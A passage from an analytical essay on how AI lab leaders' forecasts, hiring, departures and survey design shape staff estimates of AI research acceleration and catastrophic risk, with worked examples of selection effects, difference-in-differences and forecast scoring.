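By autumn the disagreement about what staff meant by "productivity" had become more urgent, because overall progress was approaching twice the old rate. In its November 2026 assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous.

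The published part of the evidence comes mostly from an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

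METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

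By this time employees were reporting far larger gains for themselves. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, which Slack normally displays with the names of the people who left them. If these polls worked that way, later voters could see how their colleagues had voted, and everyone's vote was visible to the others. That would make the polls very susceptible to conformity and informational cascades. METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

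The number 12 may still not be absurd. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not work on this assessment, estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would require algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing power matter about equally, researchers would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the pace requires a larger speedup, perhaps 10 times by now. She notes that this fits surprisingly well with what the staff say, but stresses that her own figure is very uncertain.

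The October numbers are also a rough test of the April disagreement. In Greenblatt's formula, staff who were 12 times faster would make overall progress almost 3 times faster at his central weight, and about 1.6 times faster at the weight implied by Anthropic's estimate. METR's best guess falls between the two, and its range includes both. If staff exaggerated, as Greenblatt thinks, that would also explain why his central weight gives too high a figure. The result doesn't settle who was right, but Anthropic seems to have overestimated how far away a doubling of progress was. It suggested that the reported speedup would have to grow tenfold first. By October the reported speedup had only tripled, and METR thought progress had already about doubled.

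Anthropic's own descriptions of its pace moved towards the threshold over the same months:

- In April, Anthropic put the effect of AI on overall progress below 2 times.
- In the public version of its August risk report, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low. It also added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."
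- In late September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate was at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz recalls.
- In early November, in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports.

METR calculated from figures in the private August report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but they give readers quite different ideas of how close the company was to a twofold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold".

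Anthropic changed the threshold between April and July. In April it said that it cared only about acceleration caused by AI, so a doubling due partly to hiring would not have counted. Under the July version, as Cotra summarises it, overall progress must be at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI. She believes that Anthropic has already crossed the July threshold. The case would be weaker under the April wording, because the AI Futures Project calculates from METR's figures that AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. If so, Anthropic's change made a warning more likely, whereas NASA's change to its definition for cracked turbine blades made one less likely.

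### Pressures in opposite directions

When a chief executive says that AI will soon do most research, employees have a reason to rate their models highly. Brinsa notes that in September 2026 Amodei warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. An employee who believed this might well choose a higher number in a productivity poll the following month.

A survey meant to show that a model is still below a threshold pushes answers down rather than up. Staff know that a high answer could bring stricter safeguards, more paperwork or a delayed release, and some at Anthropic were also messaged and asked what they had meant. The same engineer could overstate how much AI speeds her up in a Slack poll and understate what the model can do on a safety form, so that neither answer matched her private estimate.

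Anthropic faces a similar conflict when it writes for different readers. If it writes "not yet" in a risk report, it doesn't have to do the more comprehensive analysis that its policy would otherwise require. In a share prospectus, companies have a legal incentive to mention anything that might soon affect them, so "may imminently meet" is the natural phrase there. Anthropic may also just have been reporting faster progress, since the two documents are nearly three months apart.

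Leaders' forecasts are most likely to inflate staff answers about productivity and timelines, while the framing of a safety survey affects answers about thresholds. Because these two pressures act on different questions, there is little reason to expect them to cancel out. A lab could end up with both overly optimistic plans and overly reassuring risk reports, based on answers from the same staff.

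None of this shows that Amodei's forecasts changed anyone's answer. Anthropic has not published what the respondents thought before they heard the forecasts, and nobody appears to have asked them what had shaped their views. The low answers about Opus 4.6 are also not evidence that they ignored him. The survey asked only about the following three months, and he and the company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 at the earliest, so someone who fully accepted that forecast could still have chosen the lowest option.

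The survey's coarse options would also have hidden most of any influence Amodei had. If an employee's own evidence suggested a 20 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher by the spring, and his forecasts had moved her to 45 per cent, she would still have ticked "below 50 per cent". A much smaller shift, from 48 to 52 per cent, would have put her among the people who got a message.

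## How far staff disagree with their leaders, and what happens when they do

Many lab employees disagree with their leaders' public predictions. In a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he knew of only two people at Anthropic who shared the company's early date for powerful AI, Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, though many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. Greenblatt is an outsider describing the people he knows, who probably think about timelines more than the average engineer does.

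Greenblatt's own view was that powerful AI was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. If his impression was right, the views of Anthropic's staff fell between his and Amodei's, and were probably closer to Amodei's. Staff would hold such views if they gave their chief executive's forecast some weight, if they had seen better evidence than Greenblatt, or if they had joined Anthropic because they already expected powerful AI soon.

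OpenAI's staff and leaders may differ widely over extinction risk. In an online discussion, one employee described colleagues who have no strong view on the subject despite their leaders' warnings. The employee thought this was normal, and doubted that the average Waymo engineer has strong beliefs about the future of self-driving cars either. In the employee's view, people think about their pay, coworkers and families, and leaders find it very hard to make them believe anything in particular. On this account, the disagreement can last without a taboo because few people care enough to argue it out.

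That is one person's impression of a large company. Even if it is accurate, those colleagues might not give independent estimates. Someone who has never thought about a question has no estimate of their own, and people who feel they know little about a subject tend to anchor more. An indifferent engineer asked for a date in a staff survey may write down the only one he has heard.

Few named employees have published estimates that can be compared with a leader's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. These are different outcomes, so it is hard to tell which man is more worried.

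Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compares Hubinger's figure with the 10 per cent that machine learning researchers typically gave in a 2022 survey when asked about losing control of AI. The survey question, unlike Hubinger's estimate, had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic than the typical respondent. Some lab staff are far less worried. In 2025 an OpenAI employee said publicly that there was only a tiny chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades, partly because the employee expected dangerous systems to take a long time to arrive.

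Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The reverse was true at NASA, where managers gave much lower estimates of the risk than working engineers did. Senior people at AI labs may be more concerned because they know more, because they spend more time with leaders who talk about the danger, or because they joined when the labs attracted a different kind of person.

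### Who joins and who leaves

A lab's staff can come to agree with its leader even if she never persuades anyone. In Van den Steen's model (*Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, 2005), a manager with strong beliefs about the right course of action attracts employees with similar beliefs, because people choose where to work partly by what they expect to succeed. He calls such a strong belief "vision" and shows that a firm may benefit from hiring a manager who has it, since shared beliefs give the firm a direction.

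Paying staff partly in shares can sort them by their beliefs about AI, even if the lab never asks about those beliefs in interviews. Suppose a lab offers two engineers the same shares, which will be worth $1 million if AI automates the lab's research by 2028 and nothing otherwise. One engineer gives this a 70 per cent chance, so she values the shares at $700,000. The other gives it 20 per cent and values them at $200,000. If a bank offers each of them $400,000 more in salary than the lab does over the same period, the first engineer will join the lab and the second will join the bank.

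Departures have a similar effect. Imagine a lab of 100 people whose leader has said 2028. Over a year, people who think automated research is far off leave more often, and the lab replaces them mostly with people who agree with the leader:

| Forecast for automated research | Staff at the start | Leave | Join | Staff a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40 | 4 | 20 | 56 |
| 2032 | 30 | 6 | 5 | 29 |
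| 2038 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The average forecast at the start is:

(40 × 2028 + 30 × 2032 + 30 × 2038) / 100 = 2032.2

After the departures alone, it is:

(36 × 2028 + 24 × 2032 + 15 × 2038) / 75 ≈ 2031.3

The new hires bring the average to 2030.7, a year and a half closer to the leader's date, although nobody has changed their mind. The median moves much further, from 2032 to 2028, because people who say 2028 are now a majority. If the lab published only the median, it would look as though the staff had come to agree with the leader.

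The OpenAI employee's account supports part of this model. The employee says many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and those who do join often become stressed and leave. Most of those who left did so because they felt unhappy or sidelined, by this account, and hardly anyone was fired for acting on such beliefs.

But the people this process removes are the ones who take the leaders' warnings most seriously. This is consistent with Van den Steen's model, which is about belief in a course of action. OpenAI's course is to build more capable AI, and a person who fully accepts Altman's warnings may conclude that nobody should build it, and stay away. If people sorted themselves by agreement with whatever a leader says, OpenAI should have filled up with people who share those worries. Altman's timeline predictions, however, attract the same people as OpenAI's course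 of action. An engineer who thinks automated research is decades off has less reason to believe Altman's date and less reason to join a company that is staking so much on it.

The account also suggests that growth can undo the sorting. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year that the employee had worked there, and recruits from Google and Amazon tended to cluster together and keep their old employers' habits. After three doublings, the original staff are at most an eighth of the company. Suppose the lab in the example grows to 200 people in the year instead of staying at 100, and its 125 recruits expect automated research in 2034 on average. The new average is:

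(75 × 2031.3 + 125 × 2034) / 200 ≈ 2033.0

The average forecast ends up later than it was at the start, even though the departures moved it earlier. In a company growing this fast, recruits affect the average more than leavers do. Many recruits probably come for the money, or because AI is fashionable, without strong views on when it will automate research.

This may explain part of what Marks saw. People who joined Anthropic in its first years chose a small company that talked constantly about danger. It has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world, and may have attracted recruits who were less worried from the beginning. In that case, senior staff would be more concerned even if nobody's view had changed since joining.

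### A dispute about jobs

The clearest public disagreement between a leader and his staff over an estimate concerns employment. In May 2025 Amodei warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far.

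Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, sets out McCrory's evidence. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many of the tasks that people use Claude to automate. McCrory also found no occupation in the government's classification for which Claude could handle every task. He did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI.

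The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's period of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030, which is 48 months, and McCrory's forecast covers only the first 14 of them:

14 / 48 ≈ 29 per cent

If Amodei spread his probability evenly over the period, McCrory disagreed with less than a third of that probability. He also accepted that hiring of young workers had weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI. He acknowledged that AI could have far larger effects if it began to automate innovation, though he did not expect this as soon as Amodei did.

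Amodei's position changed during 2026, so an economist who wanted to please him would have had trouble knowing which view to support. In January he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would expand the remaining 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive. In June he argued that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

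McCrory wasn't the first at Anthropic to give a milder picture. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasted Amodei's warning with a company report on 2 million conversations with Claude. Anthropic published both the report and its chief executive's forecasts, so it has at least made the disagreement public. Its economists may find it easier than most staff to disagree because they work from official statistics that anyone can check every month, while a colleague who doubts a predicted date for powerful AI has no comparable data to cite.

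Other Anthropic staff have agreed with Amodei about jobs. *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans* (Nolan, 2025) describes two of the company's AI researchers who expected widespread automation of white-collar work within a few years. One of them, Trenton Bricken, endorsed a five-year timeline, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out White-Collar Jobs*. The economist who studies employment did not agree with Amodei. Their professions could explain this split without any influence from him, because AI researchers see how quickly the models improve, while economists know how slowly earlier technologies changed the labour market.

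Deep Ganguli, who leads the Anthropic team that studies Claude's effects on work, was uneasy that a company warning about job losses also sells the products that may cause them. "It feels like we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths," he said, according to a TIME investigation quoted by the news site Hvylya. This conflict is over priorities, and it would exist even if everyone at Anthropic accepted Amodei's numbers.

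WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI that September. In a parting message, he told colleagues that the economic research team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. The company also said it had widened the scope of its economic research.

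If WIRED's sources were right, outsiders will see less disagreement at OpenAI than there is. Economists with unwelcome findings may not be able to publish them, and may eventually leave for an employer that will let them publish.

### Arguing from inside

Lab employees who stay can sometimes change what their leaders do. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI later supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

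These were disputes about priorities. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the company's policies ultimately depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology". Executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI, so it is hard to say how much the researchers achieved. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. If that is true, staff influence some of what leaders say in public, which is another reason why agreement between the two groups proves little.

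Only a small group of researchers has this much power. An ordinary engineer or a junior evaluator can't expect the president to cancel a donation. Curi attributes the researchers' power to their scarcity, which has pushed pay for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some lab leaders, including Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, joined staff in signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint statement by lab employees. It had 1,171 signatures in July 2026 and later more than 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI development.

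The statement shows little about the signatories' own timelines, because it describes what the leading companies "believe", which is that they could be close to automating AI research. An engineer who privately expects this in 2038 could sign that sentence honestly. Comments beside the signatures vary widely. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the labs were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger began hers with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Because the statement repeats the companies' forecasts, a politician who took the 1,171 names as independent confirmation would be counting the same forecasts twice.

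Staff give different accounts of how risky it is to speak up. In an online discussion in 2025, an Anthropic researcher called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless, and reported saying so regularly inside the company with few social consequences. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind was more worried about public statements, which might lead senior figures to see safety staff as troublemakers and so make it harder to influence decisions. A former OpenAI employee remembered being afraid to do things that might get him fired, even when he was roughly indifferent about leaving. In hindsight, he often couldn't identify anything concrete worth fearing. This resembles the silence that Detert and Edmondson found at a large technology company.

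On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive material, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi presents the firings as a sign that the company tolerates only limited dissent. OpenAI's stated reason was their handling of information, and it may have had good grounds, but colleagues who disagree with the company could still take the firings as a warning.

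It is similarly unclear why OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The company alleged that he had leaked information. He said that the document he had shared was harmless, and that a memo he had sent to the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had played any part. Neither side attributed the dismissal to his timelines. He expected AGI soon, by around 2027.

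### People who left

Most of the well-known departures were about priorities. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Altman thanked him publicly and said he looked forward to working with the new group. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Next Big AI Hit Could Also Bruise Jobs* that the founders thought OpenAI's direction was too commercial. Amodei had already rejected that explanation in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself and that the real disagreement was over how to do it. He added that it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision.

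This is very close to Van den Steen's model. People who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the right course left with the disagreement unresolved and started a second company, which others who shared their views could then join. Their departure did not itself change the average opinion across the two companies, but it made opinion within each company more uniform.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to found the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AGI approached. He found the company's ambitions plausible, and at the time gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth as a result. After the press reported on these agreements, Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI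 promised not to take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the restriction.

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent AI, resigned a month after Kokotajlo. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

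In the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism, to create an anonymous way of raising concerns and to protect people who speak out. Six of them withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

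*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. The departure that drew the most attention was that of Jacob Coxon, who resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced it in a series of posts that began by accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly, writing that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave and told her that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

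Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but his plan for Anthropic still involved building more powerful models. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, concludes that the two were never arguing about the facts, which seems mostly right. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10 per cent in a post saying that Coxon was correct, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all think the danger is serious, but differ over whether Anthropic should be building the technology anyway.

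Coxon's comparison of his two employers is useful because few people have worked at both. He said that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt locked in a race. His description of OpenAI matches the employee's account of colleagues with no strong view. Altman and Amodei both signed a public statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If staff at the two companies differ this much, their leaders' public warnings can't be the main influence on their beliefs. Hiring, daily conversation and what each company rewards seem more likely explanations. However, Coxon was giving a personal impression on the day he resigned.

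Another Anthropic engineer, Shaya Zarkesh, explained in December 2026 why he had left three months earlier. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) summarises his letter to former teammates. Zarkesh had joined in October 2024 because he thought the world would be safer if people who understood the risks built AGI. He still believes the founders were sincere, but is no longer sure the world is better off with Anthropic in it.

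According to the letter, Anthropic's staff at first seriously debated whether to improve AI capabilities at all. The company then decided to keep up with the frontier without advancing it, and now treats recursive self-improvement as a goal worth pursuing. It was very hard to get approval for any decision that might put Anthropic behind, but easy to justify relaxing a safety commitment to stay ahead.

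Zarkesh also describes pressure on staff's estimates of how responsible rival labs are, which capability surveys don't cover. Anthropic's case for racing depends on its rivals being less responsible, so staff had a reason to think as badly of them as possible, especially of OpenAI. While Zarkesh was finishing the letter, Amodei published an essay of about 4,000 words on how to control the pace of AI, with one sentence on OpenAI's proposal for measuring capabilities. Bénabou's model of collective denial predicts something similar. Someone who had justified years of racing by rivals' carelessness would find it awkward if those rivals became more careful, even though that would be good news for the world.

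### What departures reveal about those who stay

A resignation is poor evidence that the person who left had a different estimate from the colleagues who stayed. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs. Marks explained that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An employee who accepts this reasoning can stay at a lab while believing that its work might kill everyone. Another Anthropic employee has said he would quit if, among other things, the company severely or wilfully breached its safety policy or misled the public about it. He could leave over such conduct without having changed his forecast.

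Departures can still change the mix of views at a lab, but outsiders can't work out the mix from the people who leave. Suppose that 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees think the chance of a catastrophe is above 10 per cent. In one year, 20 per cent of these worried employees leave, compared with 5 per cent of the others:

300 × 0.20 = 60 worried leavers

700 × 0.05 = 35 other leavers

Worried people make up 63 per cent of those who left and 27 per cent of those who stayed (240 out of 905), down from 30 per cent before the departures. A journalist who judged the remaining staff by interviewing the leavers would greatly overestimate how worried they were. Four-fifths of the worried people are still there, so it would also be wrong to assume that they had all gone.

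Public resignations give an even more lopsided picture. People who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to explain their departure publicly, while people who think the chief executive's dates are absurd have little reason to and can quietly take another job. None of the departures described here was over a predicted date that the person leaving thought was too early. Sceptics could still be leaving every lab, so that the remaining staff expect AI sooner on average, and the public would hear almost nothing about it.

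A resignation can also change what remaining staff are willing to say. Hubinger and Marks posted their views within a day or so of Coxon's announcement, much as volunteers in Asch's experiments resisted the group more easily once they had an ally. Hubinger's and Marks's private beliefs had probably not changed overnight. Some staff had only become more outspoken, but comparing Anthropic's public statements from August and September 2026 could give the impression that they had suddenly become more alarmed.

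Zarkesh's letter describes a rare case in which working at a lab seems to have affected what someone believed, and not only what he said. The change in his perspective after he left Anthropic shocked him. Selection can't explain this, since his view changed after he had gone. Pressure to hide doubts doesn't fit well either, because he would not have been surprised to find doubts he had been hiding. The influence could have come from his colleagues, his leaders, his shares or the work itself. However, people often reinterpret a job once they have quit it. The opinion that changed was also about Anthropic's value to the world, so the letter is not evidence that Amodei's dates had shaped his timelines.

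## Ways to measure a leader's influence and to limit it

Shaya Zarkesh realised only after leaving Anthropic how much working there had affected his views. A lab could look for such effects sooner by collecting private monthly forecasts from its staff on several questions. When the chief executive next made a public prediction about one of those questions, the lab would already know what staff had thought.

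Suppose staff forecast two dates each month: when AI will automate the lab's research, and when robots will do most warehouse work. The chief executive then gives an interview about automated research and doesn't mention robots. General news about AI should move both forecasts, so the change in the robot forecast indicates how far the other would have moved without the interview. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. With A for the average forecast of automated research and B for the average forecast about robots:

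effect of the interview = (A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before)

If A moves from 2033.0 to 2031.8 and B moves from 2035.0 to 2034.6, the effect is:

(2031.8 − 2033.0) − (2034.6 − 2035.0) = −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8 years

If the chief executive said 2028 and the staff's first average was 2033, their 0.8-year shift toward her date means they gave this interview a weight, w, of 0.8/5, or 0.16. That excludes any effect of her earlier interviews, which may already have helped bring the average down to 2033.

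The method assumes that both forecasts would have moved by the same number of years without the interview. But a leader is most likely to talk about automated research just after a model has done well at it, and staff will have seen the same results. The model's effect on their forecasts would then be attributed to the interview. Staff might also bring their robot forecasts forward because of what she said about research, which would make her influence look too small. Surveying more people solves neither problem, because everyone at the company hears about the interview and the model's results in the same week.

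A lottery would help separate the leader's influence on staff estimates from the effect of the latest results. Each month the leader could write down honest forecasts on four questions, and a random draw could decide which one she announces. She would never have to say anything she didn't believe, and the choice of topic would not depend on recent results. She would have to keep the other three forecasts private until the next survey, and a chief executive who is raising money might find that difficult.

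### Telling the routes apart

The monthly comparison could show that staff had moved but not why. To find out, the lab could randomly divide its staff into four groups for one survey:

| Group | What people see first | How they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Only the question | Anonymously |
| Named | Only the question | Under their own names, for their manager to read |
| Random date | A year that a computer has visibly picked at random | Anonymously |
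| Leader's case | The leader's date and her evidence for it | Anonymously |

If the named group's average is closer to the leader's date than the plain group's average is, the difference measures pressure on reports. Each person in the random-date group would see a different year, and the slope of the group's answers against those years is the anchoring index. The lab wouldn't need loaded dice or any other deception.

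The group that sees the leader's case is subject to both anchoring and deference. If the plain group's average is 2033, the leader says 2028 and the anchoring index is 0.2, anchoring alone would lower the average by 0.2 × 5 = 1 year, to 2032. If the group that sees her case averages 2031, the other year is a response to her evidence and her authority. Showing a fifth group the evidence without her name could separate those two effects.

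Everyone in the study, including the plain group, will already have heard the leader's predictions, so the experiment measures the effect of one more exposure, which is probably smaller than her total influence. To keep the company's targets from influencing the answers, the survey should define automated research in advance and ask separately for the company's goal and the date the person expects.

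To detect selection, a lab has to follow the same people over time. In the earlier example of a lab with 100 staff, only departures and hiring moved the average, so the 75 people who stayed would show no change. The lab would also need forecasts from recruits before their first day and from leavers on their last day. Linking each person's answers from month to month requires a key, and staff may not trust a promise of anonymity if their employer holds it, so an outside organisation should hold it instead.

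### How many people the study needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of individual forecasts and δ the smallest shift worth detecting. For a 5 per cent significance test with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of size δ), the number of people in each group is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 3 years, detecting a one-year shift would take about 141 people per group, or 564 across the study's four groups. Detecting a half-year shift would take four times as many, about 565 per group or 2,260 in total.

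Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 had 16 respondents. Split into two groups of eight, a survey that size could reliably detect only a shift of about 4.2 years or more, which is larger than most of the anchoring evidence suggests. The Mythos poll, with 130 people split the same way, could detect a shift of about a year and a half. These figures assume a standard deviation of three years, which may be too small given how many people think automated research could be decades away. If the standard deviation is six years, detecting a one-year shift takes 565 people per group.

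Earlier forecasts from the same people reduce these numbers considerably. If each person's new forecast has a correlation of 0.8 with their previous one, adjusting for the previous one removes 64 per cent of the variance:

141 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 51 people per group

A large lab has enough researchers for that, but it probably doesn't have enough people whose estimates inform safety decisions, since evaluation and safety teams may number only in the dozens. In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Ryan Greenblatt said he would be most interested in employees who understand exactly what the question means and have thought about forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample. Including only those employees would reduce the numbers further.

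Labs could pool their results. Each would randomise its own staff, and an outside body would combine the differences found within each lab. Comparing the labs' averages would confuse a leader's influence with differences in whom the labs hire. The labs would have to agree on definitions, survey dates and who may publish, and their lawyers might object to competitors sharing information about their plans. Greenblatt has already asked for a third party to survey employees, managers and leaders in a standard way across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for it. That report assessed the risk from AI agents, though, and a lab may be less willing to let outsiders see how many of its staff doubt the chief executive.

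### Asking before anyone speaks

A lab can try to limit a leader's influence without measuring it first. The easiest way is to collect written estimates before a meeting starts. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that when students could see each other's estimates, the estimates became more alike and the students more confident, but the group was no more accurate. Zhi Da and Xing Huang later studied Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings. People who saw others' forecasts first made better forecasts, but the average of everyone's forecasts got worse because it contained less private information. An engineer may therefore be right to listen to the chief executive before answering, even though the lab would learn more if the engineer answered first. Collecting estimates before a meeting takes a few minutes, but it can't remove the influence of predictions that everyone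 has already heard, for example on a podcast.

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give anonymous estimates, a coordinator circulates a summary with their reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the evidence, Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They also beat a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies and lost in two. A leader can take part like anyone else, as long as nobody can recognise her answer. The method takes days or weeks of experts' time, and people may move towards the group's median without good reason, so the experts' reasons should get more attention than their numbers.

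The leader can speak last in meetings. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that groups discussed fewer options when their leader was directive than when the leader encouraged everyone to take part. But if the leader knows more than the others, they have to work without her information until she speaks. She could share her evidence at the start and keep her conclusion until the end.

A chief executive can't wait for her staff's estimates before making public predictions, because journalists and investors ask her for predictions all year. But she can say how likely she thinks each prediction is. "A 30 per cent chance by March 2028, and that is also our target" would let an engineer work out how far her view differs from his own, which he couldn't do if she only said it "could" happen. She could also say which staff estimates she relied on, so that nobody counts them twice. Nobody appears to have tested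 whether this reduces a leader's influence on staff. A stated 30 per cent also anchors staff estimates, and an exact figure may make her sound better informed than she is.

### Better questions and better incentives

Besides finer answer options, METR recommended that Anthropic word its surveys neutrally and describe how long each respondent had used the model. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues showed the value of finer options in 2018, when they rounded almost 900,000 forecasts of world events to the coarse categories that intelligence agencies use and found that the forecasts became less accurate. These changes take almost no effort, but they make new surveys hard to compare with old ones. A lab could give the old version to a random half of its staff once, to see how much the wording alone changes the answers.

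Scoring forecasts gives people a reason to be honest. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability r pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. If he really believes the probability is p, the penalty he expects is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator's expected penalty is smallest when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 20 per cent but reports 45 per cent to please her manager, her expected penalty rises from 0.16 to 0.2225. The rule works only if she cares more about the score than about her manager's approval.

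Weather forecasting shows that regular scoring can make probability estimates reliable. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that when American forecasters gave a chance of rain, it rained about as often as they predicted. But those forecasters learned from new results every day, and a forecast for 2028 yields only one result. A lab can score forecasts about next quarter's models and give more weight to people who do well, but skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones.

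Internal prediction markets are also less suited to long-range or catastrophic risks. They were more accurate than company experts on most questions that closed within months. But a contract on automated research by 2028 would tie up a trader's stake for over a year, and nobody could collect on a bet that AI would cause a global catastrophe. Markets also need enough traders, and managers who dislike the price can shut them down.

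A lab could also assign someone to argue against the leader's estimate. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups thought of better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. The best critic may therefore be an employee already known to expect a later date, if that employee is willing. The German car experts were less influenced by the suggested price after giving reasons against it, so the critic should argue against the date itself and explain what could cause the lab to miss it. The role takes up a senior person's time, and it can become a formality that lets everyone else feel they have heard the other side.

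### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

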